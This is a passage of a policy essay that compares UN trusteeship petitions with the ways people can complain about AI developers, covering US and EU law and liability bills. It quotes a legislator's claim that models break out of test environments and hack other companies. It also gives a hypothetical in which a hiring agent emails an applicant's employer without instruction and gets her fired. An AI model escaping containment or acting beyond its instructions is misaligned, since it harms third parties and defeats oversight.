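The law does little to fill the gap. Both companies are Delaware public benefit corporations, so their directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose. But under section 365 of Delaware's corporation law, directors owe no duty to any person because of that person's interest in the public benefit. Section 367 lets shareholders sue over the balancing if together they hold at least 2 per cent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million. Even if the stated purpose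 is to benefit humanity, only shareholders who meet this threshold can enforce the duty.

The OpenAI Foundation also answers to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities. A member of the public can write to them, and they decide whether to investigate, much as the Council could decide under the Charter whether to examine a petition.

Five trustees who had to answer thousands of letters about refunds and rude chatbots would have less time for the questions they exist to consider, such as whether a model is too dangerous to release. A small independent office could examine complaints first and send the trustees only those that suggest the company has departed from its mission. The trustees would then have a source of information about the company that the company does not control.

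California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires the largest developers to let certain employees report serious dangers anonymously and to send them monthly updates on the investigation. It also requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to accept reports of critical safety incidents from the public. Public reporting is a good way to give a warning, but it was not designed to give an injured person a remedy.

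### Liability under the draft SAFE AI Act

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released the discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues report that the bill would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. It would therefore cover people who have no contract with the developer, whom a company's customer service and terms of use tend to leave out.

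People need a way to complain about those who control AI. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs complained that companies' "own models break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". A business attacked this way may never have bought anything from the developer, and the model may not be on the market.

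The bill would also place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone, including the company's own staff, uses them. The evaluators would have far more access than the UN's visiting missions had. Under the other two major bills, MONITOR and Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, independent organisations would do the checking.

Trahan has proposed a separate liability bill, the CLAIM Act. It would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, Wu (2026) reported in October in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter control of AI, wants to go further with a model bill on strict liability. Under strict liability, a victim has to prove that the developer's activity caused the harm, but not that the developer was careless. The law has long treated blasting and the storage of explosives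 this way.

Negligence is hard to prove when a few companies hold the evidence about design and training. The institute calls this "an impossible burden", which is too strong, because American courts can order a company to hand over documents. But the victim still has to know what to ask for and pay experts to understand the documents. The Trusteeship Council depended on governments' accounts for a similar reason, even though it had a secretariat to help.

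Strict liability has a drawback too, because a developer that must pay for every accident, however careful it was, may keep useful products off the market. This objection is weaker for the disasters the institute has in mind, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon, than for everyday mistakes.

None of this is law. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only 18 months after Congress passed it, although the Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost at once.

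### One complaint by two routes

In a hypothetical case, Aoife, an accountant in Cork, applies for a job through a recruitment firm that uses an AI agent running on an American company's model. The agent rejects her. It also emails her current employer to check her work history, although nobody told it to, and her employer dismisses her for looking for another job.

Under the EU AI Act, Aoife first asks the recruitment firm for an explanation. Recruitment is on the Annex III list, but the firm may reply that the high-risk rules do not apply yet. If it does answer, it has to explain only the rejection. Article 86 probably does not cover the email that lost her the job, because the email was not a decision the firm made based on the agent's output.

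She then complains to the Irish authorities under Article 85. Ireland has named its point of contact, so she can at least find out where to write. The authority could demand the firm's records and might discover that the agent had emailed hundreds of other employers. It could order the firm to stop using the agent. But it would be asking whether a company broke the AI Act, and any fine would go to public funds, not to Aoife.

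She would have to sue to get money. The EU planned to make this easier with an AI Liability Directive, which would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault caused the harm. The European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who wants new rules. A revised EU law on defective products covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but it compensates people for injury, damage to property and loss of data, not for a lost job alone. Aoife's best chance may be a claim under data protection law, because the email disclosed personal information about her.

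If Aoife lived in Ohio and the SAFE AI Act had taken effect as drafted, she could sue the developer. The email looks like an unintended action against a third party, since nobody instructed the agent to send it and she had no contract with the developer. The company would have to respond to her claim. Her lawyer could ask for the agent's logs, she could contradict the company's account before anyone decided, and a judgment in her favour would be enforceable. She would be in a far better position than the UPC was in the Owono case.

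The route has its own obstacles. The developer may argue that the recruitment firm set up the agent badly. According to the Future of Life Institute, developers also use contracts with other businesses to shift responsibility to them. A year's salary may be too little to attract a lawyer to a case that needs expert witnesses. A court that awards Aoife damages might also do nothing for the other applicants, whom the Irish regulator could have helped with one order.

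If Aoife stays in Cork, she may not be able to sue in the United States. American courts generally presume that federal statutes do not apply to events abroad unless Congress has clearly said otherwise, and they often tell foreign claimants to sue at home.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Unlike the Meru, people with a complaint about AI often have courts that can rule against the steward. In a country with independent courts, a complaint channel can concentrate on problems that courts handle badly, such as small losses, patterns that affect many people slightly, and dangers that have not yet injured anyone.

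Customers can also switch to a competitor's assistant, whereas inhabitants of a trust territory could leave their administering authority only by emigrating. This gives companies a reason to listen to their users that administering authorities lacked. Switching does not help Aoife, who did not choose the agent that read her application, or a company whose systems a model attacked during testing. It is also little use against a risk that all the leading developers create together.

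A trust territory had borders and, almost always, one responsible government, whereas an AI system can be trained in one country, adapted by a company in a second and used against somebody in a third. But each of the channels above belongs to one company or one legal system. An international body could forward complaints to the right regulator and publish those that nobody answered. This would require much less agreement among states than a court with power over all of them.

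Trusteeship was also supposed to end in self-government or independence, so petitioners could measure a government's progress and demand a date. AI stewards generally promise to benefit people without saying whether or when those people will get control. Anyone who complains that a steward has held power too long therefore has no agreed standard to cite.

### When software can read every letter

A language model could now go through a year's letters from the French Cameroons in hours. It could translate them, group the duplicates, pick out a report of a beating at the end of a letter about independence, and draft an acknowledgement to each writer in their own language. So a well-funded AI company can hardly claim that it receives too many complaints to read.

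If a company that controls AI uses its own model to read and sort complaints about itself, the model may misclassify them in ways that suit the company, even if nobody intended this. Independent staff could check a random sample of the rejected complaints and publish how many were wrongly rejected. Without enough time to check properly, they would mostly approve what they were given, as the Council's committee seems to have done.

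The same software can write complaint letters, so one person could send a regulator a hundred thousand different ones in a day, all plausible and none from a real victim. The number of petitions was already a poor guide to opinion in Togoland in 1955, and the number of complaints will be a worse one now. Requiring proof of identity would reduce the problem, but it would also expose people who have reason to stay anonymous. An independent office could verify their identities and keep their names from the steward.

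Reading complaints also takes less work than investigating them. Even if the UN had read every petition perfectly in 1956, it would still have had hundreds of specific complaints from one territory. For each one, someone needed to question the police, see the medical records and hear the petitioner's answer to the official account. Software can help an investigator search a company's logs, but only if the company is required to hand them over.
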